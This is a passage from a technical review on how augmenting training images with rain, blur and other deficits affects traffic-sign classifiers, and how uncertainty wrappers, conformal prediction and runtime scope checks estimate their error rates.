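The error rises whenever $\lambda_2$ is more than three times $\lambda_1$, that is, when the weight that got worse belongs to a feature that matters much more in ordinary data. The error cannot rise this way if the augmented data determine every weight, so augmentation that covers few conditions, or few signs in each condition, is riskier in this model than augmentation that covers many.

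Raghunathan and colleagues observed a similar pattern in neural networks on CIFAR-10. They used adversarial training, which alters each training image in whatever small way most misleads the current network. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the drop was smaller with more labelled images. Random rotations and shifts did not reduce accuracy (94.6% without, 95.1% with). Randomly added rain is more like these random changes than like a deliberate attack, so the large drop from adversarial training is weak evidence against augmenting road images.

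Raghunathan and colleagues also tested a remedy called robust self-training. An ordinary network labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second network then trains on these and the original images, with alterations applied to both. With 500,000 unlabelled images, accuracy after adversarial training rose from 87.3% to 91.8% on ordinary images and from 45.8% to 58.5% on attacked ones. For linear models, they prove that the method never raises the error on ordinary inputs, assuming unlimited unlabelled data from the target distribution. A fleet of cars could collect large amounts of such data, and the footage would contain each condition about as often as the cars encounter it.

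### What heavy augmentation teaches a network to ignore

He and colleagues, whose risk bound appears above, distinguish between major features, which nearly settle the class of an image, and minor features, which say little about it. Let $h(x)$ be the features that a network extracts from an image and $W$ the weights of its last layer. For random alterations $g$, the average loss is approximately

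$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[\ell(W^\top h(g(x)), y)\big] \approx \ell(W^\top \bar h, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_g\big[\Delta^\top H \Delta\big], \qquad \Delta = W^\top\big(\bar h - h(g(x))\big)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average of the features over all alterations, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. The second term is large when the network puts weight on features that the alterations change a lot, so training shrinks those weights. This is useful if the features are minor. For example, inverting the colours of handwritten digits teaches a network to ignore the colour of the ink. But mirroring the digits would disturb a major feature, their orientation, so developers avoid it.

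Blur on a speed-limit sign fills the small gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8. These gaps are the best clue in a sharp image, but a network trained mostly on blurred signs may learn to rely on coarser clues even when the gaps are visible.

Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, measured how much fine detail networks use. They filtered fine detail out of CIFAR-10 test images, then gradually restored it. A network trained with RandAugment, which applies two or three randomly chosen alterations to each image, reached its best accuracy with considerably less detail than a network trained without augmentation. RandAugment still gave higher accuracy on clean images (95.8%, against 93.8% with only mirroring and cropping). Ignoring some detail therefore did not reduce overall accuracy on these ten classes, which include cats, ships and lorries,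 but speed-limit signs, which differ only in small digits, would be a harder test.

### Finishing on less-augmented data

Heavy augmentation adds data but can raise the loss on the original training images, which is the leading term of the bound. To measure this, He and colleagues trained a small network, PreActResNet-18, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each.

| Training method | Loss on altered training images | Loss on clean training images | Loss on clean training images after finishing |
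|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (mirroring and cropping) | 0.0033 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| Mixup (blends two images and their labels) | 1.356 | 0.098 | 0.0024 |
| Manifold Mixup (blends inside the network) | 1.253 | 0.067 | 0.0022 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 0.785 | 0.014 | 0.0008 |
| AutoAugment | 0.245 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |

Mixup left the loss on clean training images about 90 times as high as standard training did. The last column shows the effect of the remedy He and colleagues propose. They train with heavy augmentation for most of the time (here, 400 passes over the data), then switch it off and continue for 50 passes at a low learning rate with only mirroring and cropping. The same network's loss on clean images fell to 0.0024, so a lack of capacity to fit them cannot explain the higher loss with Mixup. With AutoAugment, the network fitted clean images almost perfectly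 even before the switch.

Finishing in this way also improved accuracy on test images. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent before and after the final stage.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 (larger) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.63 → 94.48 | 75.79 → 76.06 | 81.15 | 76.39 |
| Mixup | 95.92 → 96.26 | 78.95 → 80.85 | 82.11 → 84.25 | 77.47 → 77.69 |
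| Manifold Mixup | 95.81 → 96.07 | 80.19 → 81.39 | 83.02 → 84.77 | – |
| CutMix | 96.21 → 96.38 | 79.75 → 80.46 | 82.75 → 83.40 | – |
| AutoAugment | 96.02 → 96.20 | 79.33 → 80.09 | 83.85 → 85.24 | 77.83 → 77.98 |

All the heavily augmented networks were more accurate than the standard ones even before the final stage, so in these experiments the mismatch between training and test images reduced the benefit of augmentation but never eliminated it. The mismatch lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points on CIFAR-100 and about 0.2 on ImageNet. This loss grew when He and colleagues trained the small network with AutoAugment for 1,000 passes instead of 400. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.33% to 78.16%, but a longer final stage raised it to 80.38%.

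The loss in performance was larger when He and colleagues reused the ImageNet networks to locate objects in another collection, PascalVOC. The detection score was 72.0 with standard pretraining, 67.4 with Mixup and 70.5 with AutoAugment. After the final stage, the Mixup and AutoAugment scores rose to 73.3 and 73.1. They suggest that heavy augmentation had made the networks give little weight to location information, because classification does not need it.

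Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues question whether the gain from switching augmentation off comes only from removing the mismatch. They found that switching off augmentations with the same Affinity, and so the same apparent distance from clean images, could raise accuracy by different amounts. For example, mirroring every image and then stopping gave higher accuracy than mirroring half of the images throughout, although mirrored photographs look ordinary. The unmirrored images were new to the network, so the switch also added variety. For many harmful augmentations, however, switching off only restored the accuracy of training on clean images.

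For a car, "less-augmented" data would have to match the proportions of the operating distribution, because clean images alone would leave out real rain and darkness. But steam would then appear in only 1% of images again, and the network might lose some of what it had learned about steam. He and colleagues did not measure accuracy on degraded images after the final stage, so their tables do not rule this out.

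### Apparent size and normalisation

Augmentation can also shift a property that nobody meant to change. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, examined the usual practice of cutting a random part out of each training image and enlarging it to a fixed size. In tests, the network instead receives the central part of the whole image, so objects look smaller than in training. The ratio of an object's apparent sizes is

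$$\frac{r_{test}}{r_{train}} = \sigma \cdot \frac{K_{test}}{K_{train}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the side of the random cut-out as a fraction of the image's side (between 0.28 and 1), and the $K$ values are the sizes in pixels to which the test image and the training cut-out are scaled. With common settings, the ratio averages about 0.8 and can be as low as a third.

Touvron and colleagues corrected this by enlarging the test images. A ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel crops correctly classified 77.0% of ImageNet test images at 224 pixels, 78.4% at 288 and 76.6% at 448. Larger images also contain more detail, which might account for part of the gain. But training on smaller crops also helped. With some fine-tuning, a network trained at 128 pixels and tested at 224 reached 77.1%, slightly more than the one trained at 224.

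Beyond a certain size, enlarged images disrupt the network's activations, whose typical values depend on input size. Touvron and colleagues therefore retrained only the final classification layer and the last normalisation layer, using the original training images prepared in the same way as the test images. This raised accuracy to 79.0% at 384 pixels. As in the experiments by He and colleagues, a short final training stage on data resembling the test data recovered one or two points of lost accuracy.

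BatchNorm, a common normalisation layer, subtracts the mean of each internal signal and divides by its standard deviation. In operation, it takes both values from averages collected during training. If half of the training images are dark, these averages reflect a mixture of bright and dark images that is rare on the road.

Merchant and colleagues tested whether the shift between augmented training images and test images matters by giving a network two sets of BatchNorm layers. They sent heavily altered training images through an auxiliary set and milder ones through a main set, then used only the main set for testing. When the main set received only clean images, which should match the test images best, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.6 points lower than with plain RandAugment. Accuracy was 0.5 points higher than with plain RandAugment when the main set received images with mild alterations,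 including Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image.

They then added the changes one at a time. Mixing mildly altered images into the training data, with a single set of layers, raised accuracy from 95.8% to 96.1%. Separate means and standard deviations added nothing, and separate learned rescaling added 0.2 points. In this experiment, therefore, averages computed on the wrong images are a poor explanation for the accuracy lost to augmentation. Most of the benefit came from including milder images, which a developer can do without changing the network. The complete method produced a larger gain, from 93.2% to 95.2%, in a network trained with strong pixel noise, which is closer to a quality deficit than most of RandAugment's alterations are.

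Compared with RandAugment, using the main set of layers lowered the error on clean images from 4.2% to 3.7% but raised the average error on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C from 15.9% to 19.1%. If the images in operation were a mixture of these two kinds, the main set would make fewer errors overall as long as corrupted images made up less than about 14% of them. Averaging the predictions from both sets of layers kept most of both advantages but requires running the network twice. On ImageNet, the main set did better on both clean and corrupted images.

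### Losses in single classes

Data augmentation can raise average accuracy while sharply lowering accuracy on some classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with random crops, varying the minimum crop size and training 20 networks for each setting. Smaller crops raised average accuracy, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on the class "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown". The class-dependent losses persisted when they reused the networks on iNaturalist, which has 10,000 classes, and accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30%.

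Their explanation is that an alteration may preserve the label of one class but destroy that of another. Heavy blur, for example, leaves a stop sign recognisable by its shape and colour, but can make an 80 sign indistinguishable from a 30 sign. A network that fits such images learns to answer "80" for some pictures of a 30 sign. However, augmentation is not the only technique that affects classes unevenly. Balestriero and colleagues found similar differences between classes with weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small without altering any image.

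In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) found that faulty labels exaggerate these losses. ImageNet gives each picture one label, even if it shows several objects or fits two classes that mean almost the same thing. When the researchers counted every plausible label as correct, the average loss in the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 percentage points to 1. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11.

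A small crop from a picture of a car may show only a wheel but still be labelled "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. In the classes most affected by the remaining losses, about 53% of the confusions were between closely related things, such as a frying pan and a wok, 21% between things that often appear together, 16% between nearly identical classes, and 10% between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow. Traffic signs have clear definitions, so ambiguous labels should be less of a problem, but many signs look similar.

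The pattern also suggests which classes need weaker augmentation. Balestriero and colleagues had tried to protect the affected classes by exempting them from augmentation, but this made the problem worse. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened augmentation for the 50 classes that the network had begun to predict more often for images of other classes, such as "car" in the example.

| Augmentation | All 1,000 classes | 50 affected classes | Other 950 classes |
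|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for all classes | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for all classes | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the affected classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Weaker for the classes given by mistake | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

If a network starts to read 30s as 80s after training on blurred images, the approach of Kirichenko and colleagues would be to blur the 80s less. They also recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two models' confusions. This matters for road signs because a car that reads 30 as 80 may speed up, which is more dangerous than slowing down after reading 80 as 30.

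### Large pretrained models

Most of these experiments used networks trained from scratch on a single dataset. Many newer vision systems start from a large model pretrained on hundreds of millions of images, which may already include many taken in rain or darkness. There is little direct evidence on whether heavy augmentation reduces such models' accuracy on ordinary images, and the results for newer network designs are mixed.

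Balestriero and colleagues measured the share of ImageNet classes in which random cut-outs failed to improve accuracy, at the 95% confidence level. The share was 4.5% for ResNet-50, 1.0% for a vision transformer (a design that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another) and 0.1% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. However, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a small vision transformer lost accuracy in a similar set of classes. Weakening augmentation for ten classes raised its accuracy on the affected classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. Both groups trained these models on ImageNet, so their results show the influence of design but not of large-scale pretraining.

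OpenAI trained its CLIP model on 400 million pairs of images and texts. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) recounts that further training on ImageNet raises CLIP's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures but erodes its unusual robustness to other kinds of image. Averaging the model's weights from before and after this training raises ordinary accuracy without reducing robustness. For a large pretrained model, keeping the last stage of training close to ordinary conditions could therefore harm performance in rare ones, which is the reverse of the problem that He and colleagues set out to solve.

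*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that training vision transformers further on blurred images improved their accuracy on new blurred images, especially those with the heaviest blur, but hardly changed their accuracy on noisy images. Likewise, training on noisy images hardly changed accuracy on blurred ones. These results do not establish how such training affects accuracy on clean images. According to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), researchers have studied large pretrained models' responses to deliberate attacks more than their responses to everyday image changes.

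### When broad training costs ordinary accuracy

The same augmentation can raise accuracy on one dataset and lower it on another. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares five methods on four datasets. The first row gives accuracy on clean test images without these methods, and the other rows give the change from each method in percentage points.

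| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.25% | 64.82% | 64.74% | 69.48% |
| AugMix | +5.35 | +5.58 | +0.34 | −0.15 |
| RandAugment | +5.52 | +9.38 | +5.35 | −0.63 |
| PixMix (blends in abstract patterns) | +5.50 | +9.86 | +2.23 | −2.62 |
| DeepAugment | −9.33 | −15.57 | +4.76 | −4.43 |
| Style augmentation (replaces colours and textures) | +0.34 | −26.06 | −14.14 | −15.13 |

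Moderate alterations brought large gains on the three small collections and small losses on ImageNet, probably because additional variety is worth less when ordinary images are already plentiful. But He and colleagues found a gain of more than one point on ImageNet with AutoAugment, and Merchant and colleagues found one with RandAugment, so a gain does not require a shortage of ordinary images. Both groups used ResNet-50 and trained for a long time (300 and 180 passes, respectively). Network size and training length probably matter too.

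The strength of the alteration matters more consistently. Replacing an image's textures lowered performance by 14 to 26 points on three of the four collections, whereas AugMix never lowered it by more than 0.15 points. By this standard, light drizzle on a traffic sign is unlikely to do much harm, but blur or dirt that hides the digits could, particularly if it affects most of the training images.

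The training set used by Groß and colleagues contains only 522 series of signs, so it resembles the small collections more than ImageNet. Their augmentation may therefore have raised accuracy even on clear images. Accuracy is most likely to fall on pairs of signs that differ in fine detail, when deficits are severe enough to hide that detail or too slight to recognise. If it falls, the experiments by He and colleagues and by Touvron and colleagues suggest that a short final stage of training on realistic images can recover much of the loss. A developer can check with little effort whether accuracy under rare deficits survives that stage.

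## The case for calibrating on representative data, whatever the training mix

A developer can obtain sound uncertainty estimates without settling the dispute about training mixes, provided that each dataset has its own purpose. On this view, the training data may contain as much rain or steam as helps the network learn. The calibration and test data should represent the conditions the system will meet in service, because they are used for measurement.

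Suppose that a developer has finished training a classifier $f$ and has sorted all inputs into groups, such as "heavy rain" and "dry daylight". In operation, the error rate in group $G$ is

$$e_G = P_{op}(f(X) \neq Y \mid X \in G)$$

where $P_{op}$ is the operating distribution. The training mix has shaped $f$, but it does not appear anywhere else in the formula. If the developer draws new images from the operating distribution and counts the errors in each group, the counts give an unbiased estimate of $e_G$, whether or not the classifier ever trained on rain. A badly trained classifier receives a high estimate, and the estimate is right.

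Kläs and Sembach (2019) turned this idea into a method in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*. An uncertainty wrapper is a separate, interpretable model that estimates the probability that a black-box classifier is wrong in the current conditions. The usual alternative is to get the estimate from the network itself. But researchers have widely questioned using a network's raw output scores for this, according to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), and methods with provably accurate estimates are too slow for real-time use. The German specification DIN SPEC 92005, published in January 2024, uses wrappers as an example of how to meet its requirements, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*. An international successor is due by early 2028, according to IABG's *AI Assurance*.

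### Building a wrapper

The developer first chooses quality factors, which are measurable conditions that may affect the classifier's errors, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens. A rain sensor or a second neural network can measure them at run time. The calibration data should contain readings from the same sensors, because a sensor that misses drizzle will put some drizzly images in the "dry" group.

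The next step is to grow a decision tree that predicts the classifier's errors. The tree sorts images by a series of yes-or-no questions about the quality factors, for example whether it is raining harder than 2 mm per hour. Each final group is a leaf. Groß and colleagues grew their tree on the training data and allowed up to eight questions in a row. At each point, the algorithm picks the question that most reduces the Gini index, which is $2p(1-p)$ for a group with error rate $p$. If a question divides a group into parts with shares $q$ and $1-q$ and error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the index falls by

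$$2q(1-q)(p_1 - p_2)^2$$

The algorithm therefore favours questions that separate high from low error rates and leave many images on both sides.

The developer then runs the calibration images through the tree and prunes it, merging small leaves until each one holds enough images. Each leaf gets an upper bound that its true error rate is unlikely to exceed. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 images per leaf and set the bounds at 99.9% confidence.

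The last step is a check at run time that the input lies within the scope for which the developer built and tested the classifier. Nobody can collect representative data for everything outside that scope, so *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* makes the worst-case assumption that the classifier is never right there. If $v$ is the probability that an input is out of scope and $u_{leaf}$ is the value of its leaf, the total uncertainty is

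$$u = 1 - (1 - v)(1 - u_{leaf})$$

*Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* (Kläs and Jöckel) gives the example of a classifier built for Germany that reports a 50 km/h sign on three occasions. In dry weather in Mannheim, the wrapper puts the uncertainty below 0.2%. With 7 mm of rain per hour in the same place, the uncertainty is at most 1.7%. In New York it is 100%, whatever the weather, because the position is out of scope.

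Each step improves a different part of the Brier score. According to Kläs and Jöckel, scope checks reduce the variance, sorting images into leaves increases resolution, and calibration reduces unreliability. The confidence limits make overconfident estimates less likely.

### What the training mix still affects

The mix of data used to grow the tree influences which questions it contains. In the invented example with four conditions, a single question can separate one condition from the other three. The best first question on the equal mix is whether the lens is steamed, but on the operating mix it is whether the image is clear, because steam affects only 1% of images there and so $q(1-q)$ is tiny. A surplus of steamed images therefore helps the algorithm find a rare condition in which the classifier often fails.

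The leaf values, in contrast, have to come from representative data. Suppose that pruning has merged rain and steam into one leaf. The classifier is wrong on 10% of images with rain and 40% of images with steam, so the leaf's error rate is 25% if the two are equally common. In operation, rain is twelve times as common as steam, so the leaf's error rate is 12.3%. A developer who took the value from the equal mix would roughly double the stated uncertainty for every rainy image.

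Unsuitable training data can make the tree less useful without making its values wrong. Each training image used by Groß and colleagues shows only one deficit, so once the tree has split on rain, a split on darkness cannot separate the rainy images any further. Calibration images with both rain and darkness then end up in the same leaf as images with rain in daylight. The leaf's value is right on average, but too low for the dark images and too high for the others. A network that has nearly memorised its training images also makes few errors on them, which leaves little data for the tree to learn from. Growing the tree on a separate augmented dataset would avoid this second problem.

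Decision trees also produce abrupt changes in uncertainty estimates. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* gives the example of a pedestrian whose distance grows from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, which can move the image into a leaf with a very different estimate. The study compared five smoother alternatives. Random forests, which average many trees, looked most promising by the Brier score, but all five were harder to interpret and slower to run.

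### From error counts to an upper bound

If a leaf contains $n$ independent calibration images and the classifier is wrong on $k$ of them, a standard upper bound is the error rate $u$ at which so few errors would be very unlikely. At 99.9% confidence, $u$ solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = 0.001$$

For a leaf without errors, only the first term remains. The probability of $n$ right answers in a row is $(1-u)^n$, and setting it to 0.001 gives

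$$u = 1 - 0.001^{1/n}$$

which is roughly $6.9/n$ when $n$ is large.

| Images in the leaf, all classified correctly | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 29.2% |
| 200 | 3.4% |
| 500 | 1.4% |
| 960 | 0.72% |
| 3,450 | 0.20% |
| 10,000 | 0.07% |

Even with no errors in 200 images, the upper bound on the error rate is therefore 3.4%. With 10 errors, the observed rate is 5% and the bound is almost 12%. With 500 errors in 10,000 images, the observed rate is still 5%, but the bound is only about 5.7%. The minimum leaf size is a compromise, because small leaves make the wrapper underconfident and large leaves mix conditions with different error rates.

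This compromise is worst for rare conditions. Groß and colleagues calibrated on ten frames from each of their 392 series under 28 settings, for a total of 109,760 images. A condition must make up at least 0.18% of these to fill its own leaf. Without the 28 settings, there would be 3,920 images and the minimum would be 5.1%. Steam, which we assumed earlier to make up 1%, would then have to be grouped with other images in a leaf.

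The confidence level also applies to each leaf separately. A tree with eight levels of questions can have up to 256 leaves, and if each bound has a 0.1% probability of failing, the probability that at least one fails can be as high as about 26%. A developer who wants 99.9% confidence in the whole tree needs a higher confidence level for each leaf, which requires more calibration images or higher bounds.

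### Results for traffic signs

Groß and colleagues tested a wrapper that estimates uncertainty for each image separately. They also used voting, taking the network's most frequent answer for a sign so far as the current answer. Voting reduced the error rate from 7.89% to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image, but it also meant deciding how to combine the uncertainties of the separate images.

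They compared three simple rules with a second wrapper designed for series. One rule multiplies the uncertainties, which is correct only if errors are independent. The other two take the lowest and the highest uncertainty so far, respectively. The second wrapper adds four quality factors that describe the series, such as the share of earlier answers that agree with the current vote.

| Answer | Source of the uncertainty | Brier score | Resolution | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
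|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | Wrapper for single images | 0.0661 | 0.0075 | 0.0009 | 0.000007 |
| Vote | Wrapper for single images | 0.0498 | 0.0039 | 0.0011 | 0.00004 |
| Vote | Product of the uncertainties | 0.0490 | 0.0092 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| Vote | Lowest uncertainty so far | 0.0481 | 0.0060 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| Vote | Highest uncertainty so far | 0.0588 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 | 0.0000005 |
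| Vote | Wrapper for series | 0.0356 | 0.0180 | 0.0010 | 0 |

Both wrappers were almost free of overconfidence even though the network had trained on a very different mix of images, which is good evidence for the view's central claim. However, the single-image wrapper distinguished poorly between easy and hard cases. Its resolution was about a tenth of the variance of 0.0726, while the series wrapper's was about a third (0.0180 of 0.0526).

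Multiplying the uncertainties across a series of images gave a slightly better Brier score than ignoring the series, but nearly all of the unreliability in the multiplied estimates was overconfidence. Two images with an uncertainty of 10% each yield 1%, and ten yield one in ten billion. But if the lens is steamed up, the network may misread all ten images for the same reason. A safety engineer should therefore check overconfidence separately from the overall Brier score.

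The wrapper for series gave its lowest uncertainty, 0.72%, in 65.9% of cases. A car could rely on the answer in these cases and act more cautiously in the others.

In 2021, Jöckel and Kläs compared wrappers with deep ensembles, which are sets of separately trained networks whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. According to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, the comparison covered non-ideal conditions such as limited training data and found wrappers especially beneficial there. Ensembles also require much computation and generally offer no statistical guarantee, according to the same paper. The wrapper's developers ran this comparison, so an independent one would carry more weight.

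### How many independent images are there?

The bound treats every calibration image as an independent trial, but the 109,760 images show only 392 different signs. Groß and colleagues themselves reject the product rule, which also assumes independence, because errors within a series depend strongly on one another.

The effect depends on how similar the errors on one sign are. If each of the signs contributes $m$ images and the errors on two images of the same sign have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ images are worth about

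$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Here $m$ is 280. With a correlation of 0.1, the calibration set is worth about 3,800 independent images, and with a correlation of 0.5 about 780. If the network got either all images of a sign right or all of them wrong, only 392 would remain. Even without a single error, the bound would then be 1.7%, more than twice the 0.72% that the wrapper reports.

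By a rough calculation, a moderate correlation of 0.1 would raise the reported bound from 0.72% to about 1.1% for the same observed error rate. This assumes that the leaf with the lowest uncertainty holds 65.9% of the calibration images, as it does of the test cases. It would then contain about 72,000 images, and the reported bound would correspond to an observed error rate of about 0.6%.

Small leaves are more vulnerable to correlation between images. A leaf's 200 images can come from 20 drives past a sign, with ten frames from each. If the frames from each drive are either all classified correctly or all misclassified, the upper bound on the error rate of an error-free leaf rises from 3.4% to 29%. In the extreme case, all 200 images show the same sign.

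The test results suggest that the bounds held anyway. The wrapper for series showed no overconfidence on 392 signs not used to calibrate it. Its stated uncertainties differed from the observed error rates by about three percentage points (the square root of the unreliability), always on the cautious side, which left room for some dependence. But the calibration and test signs come from the same ten hours of video and the same pool of simulated weather, so the test provides little evidence about signs filmed with another camera or in another season.

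The problem is more severe in a medical application. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built wrappers for networks that identify types of blood cell. They calibrated on 2,294,156 measured events from only 33 blood samples. If errors depended entirely on the sample, 33 error-free samples would support an upper bound of 13% on the error rate at the study's confidence level of 99%. In two of the wrappers for lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, overconfidence made up roughly 10 to 20% of the unreliability, compared with less than 1% for the single-image wrapper in the traffic-sign study. One would expect this with so few independent samples, though the lower confidence level probably contributed too.

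A developer can avoid the assumption by counting signs instead of images. They can draw one random image per sign in each leaf before computing the bound, or recompute the error rate on many random selections of whole signs and see how much it varies. Both methods give higher bounds. Lowering them again requires filming more signs, since a twenty-ninth weather setting for the same 392 signs would help little.

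### Sets of answers instead of probabilities

Conformal prediction, another method that treats the classifier as a black box, also needs representative calibration data. It produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a blurred speed-limit sign, the set might be {30, 80}, and a car could then keep to 30.

In its simplest form, the developer computes a score for each of $n$ calibration images, such as one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up and $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate. For a new image, the set $C$ includes every class whose score does not exceed the threshold. As slides by ANITI (2024), an AI institute in Toulouse, put the guarantee:

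$$P(Y_{new} \in C(X_{new})) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The proof assumes only that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This argument does not depend on how the network was trained or how good it is. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) contrasts this guarantee with uncertainty models that rely on deep learning alone, which offer no assurance that their estimates match the actual errors.

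However, the guarantee holds only on average over all images. In the invented example, the classifier is right on 95.8% of images in operation, so a set containing only its answer meets a 95% target. When the lens is steamed up, that set misses the correct answer 40% of the time. A wrapper can at least give steamed-up images their own value in a separate leaf, if there are enough of them.

Developers can also calibrate each class separately, but Löser and Biessmann report that such methods often fail when some classes have little data. Groß and colleagues used 392 signs for calibration, or about nine per class. With nine independent examples, the method cannot guarantee more than a 90% chance that the prediction set contains the correct answer, unless the set includes every possible answer.

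*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs et al., 2023) compared the two methods. The wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates for single answers, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. For sets of answers, a combination of both methods adapted best to easy and hard cases. The choice therefore depends mainly on whether the car's other systems can use a set of answers.

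Exchangeability fails if the developer calibrates on one mix of conditions and the car encounters another. It also fails if the calibration set contains many frames of the same sign, because those frames resemble one another more closely than they resemble a frame of a new sign. Taking one frame from each of 392 signs would restore exchangeability, but would limit the guarantee to about 99.7%.

A weighted form of conformal prediction can correct for a known shift. Each calibration image gets a weight equal to the ratio of its probability in operation to its probability in the calibration set:

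$$w(x) = \frac{p_{op}(x)}{p_{cal}(x)}$$

The threshold is then the score below which a share $1-\alpha$ of the total weight lies, counting the new image's own weight as if its score were infinite. If calibration and operation differ only in the shares of recognisable conditions, each image's weight is its condition's share in operation divided by that condition's share in the calibration set. For a calibration set with equal shares of clear, rainy, dark and steamed images and an operating mix of 80, 12, 7 and 1%, the weights are 3.2, 0.48, 0.28 and 0.04.

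This weakens the requirement that calibration data match operating conditions, since a developer can collect conditions in convenient proportions and correct for them afterwards by weighting. Unequal weights make the estimates less precise. In this example, 10,000 weighted images estimate an average over the operating mix about as precisely as 3,800 images drawn from that mix. The developer must also know the true share of each condition, and images within each condition must be distributed the same way in both datasets. Weighting cannot make up for a condition that is missing from the calibration set.

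Newer methods still depend on representative data. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) estimates how often a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, fails to locate a described object. It finds similar cases in a calibration set and combines the model's record on them with conformal prediction. The paper lists its dependence on a representative calibration set as a limitation.

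### Inputs outside the scope

All these guarantees lapse when the car leaves the conditions that the calibration data cover. Groß and colleagues did not build a scope check, because all their images were within the intended scope by design, but a real car needs one. For location, comparing the GPS position with a map may be enough, but unfamiliar weather or a damaged camera is harder to detect.

SafeML is a family of methods that compare recent inputs with the training data. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, extended it and tested it on traffic signs. Their method collects a batch of 50 images and reduces each one to 11 numbers derived from the network's last layer. For each number, it measures the distance between the distribution in the batch and the distribution in the training data. One such measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is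 the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x |F_{train}(x) - F_{batch}(x)|$$

The original SafeML accepts or rejects a batch by applying a fixed threshold to the distance. Farhad and colleagues instead fitted a curve that converts the distance into an expected error rate, so that a wrapper could use that rate in its scope check. They fitted the curve on images with artificial fog and frost and rejected batches with an expected error rate above 50%.

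| Corruptions in the test | Batches rejected | Of these, wrongly | Bad batches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost and fog (as in calibration) | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Frost and snow | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Motion blur and defocus blur | 13 | 5 | 0 |

The table gives the results for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. The method caught most bad batches even under unfamiliar corruptions, but many of its rejections under those corruptions were false alarms. There were few batches, and a 50% error limit is far too lenient for a car.

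Heavy augmentation also complicates this approach. If a third of the training images are dark, a batch from an ordinary sunny drive differs from the training data even though nothing is wrong. If the training data has a surplus of degraded images, the calibration set would be a better reference. Even then, 50 images from one wet drive would differ from a representative mix because they all show rain, although they are well within scope. Waiting to fill a batch also causes delay. A series in the traffic-sign benchmark has about 30 images, so a batch of 50 would take more than one sign to fill.

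In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of check and test one of each on a network that finds runways in images from landing aircraft. The first compares the aircraft's position with the specified operating conditions. The second looks for images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges is unusual compared with the training data. The third examines signals inside the network for signs of an error.

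The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Together, the three checks rejected about half of these errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images the network got right. The error rate among the accepted images was still 17.7%. The internal check alone reduced it to 18.1% while rejecting only about a tenth of all images, so adding the other two rejected many more images for little further reduction in error. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors are not yet good enough for safety-critical use.

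In moderate artificial fog, the check for unusual images rejected 79% of images, even though the network had been right on three quarters of those it rejected. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable because such conditions are rare, but they trained their network only on clear images. If the training set includes fog, such a check should accept foggy images more often, and the wrapper can then give them a suitable uncertainty. Broad augmentation can therefore widen the range of conditions in which the system remains usable.

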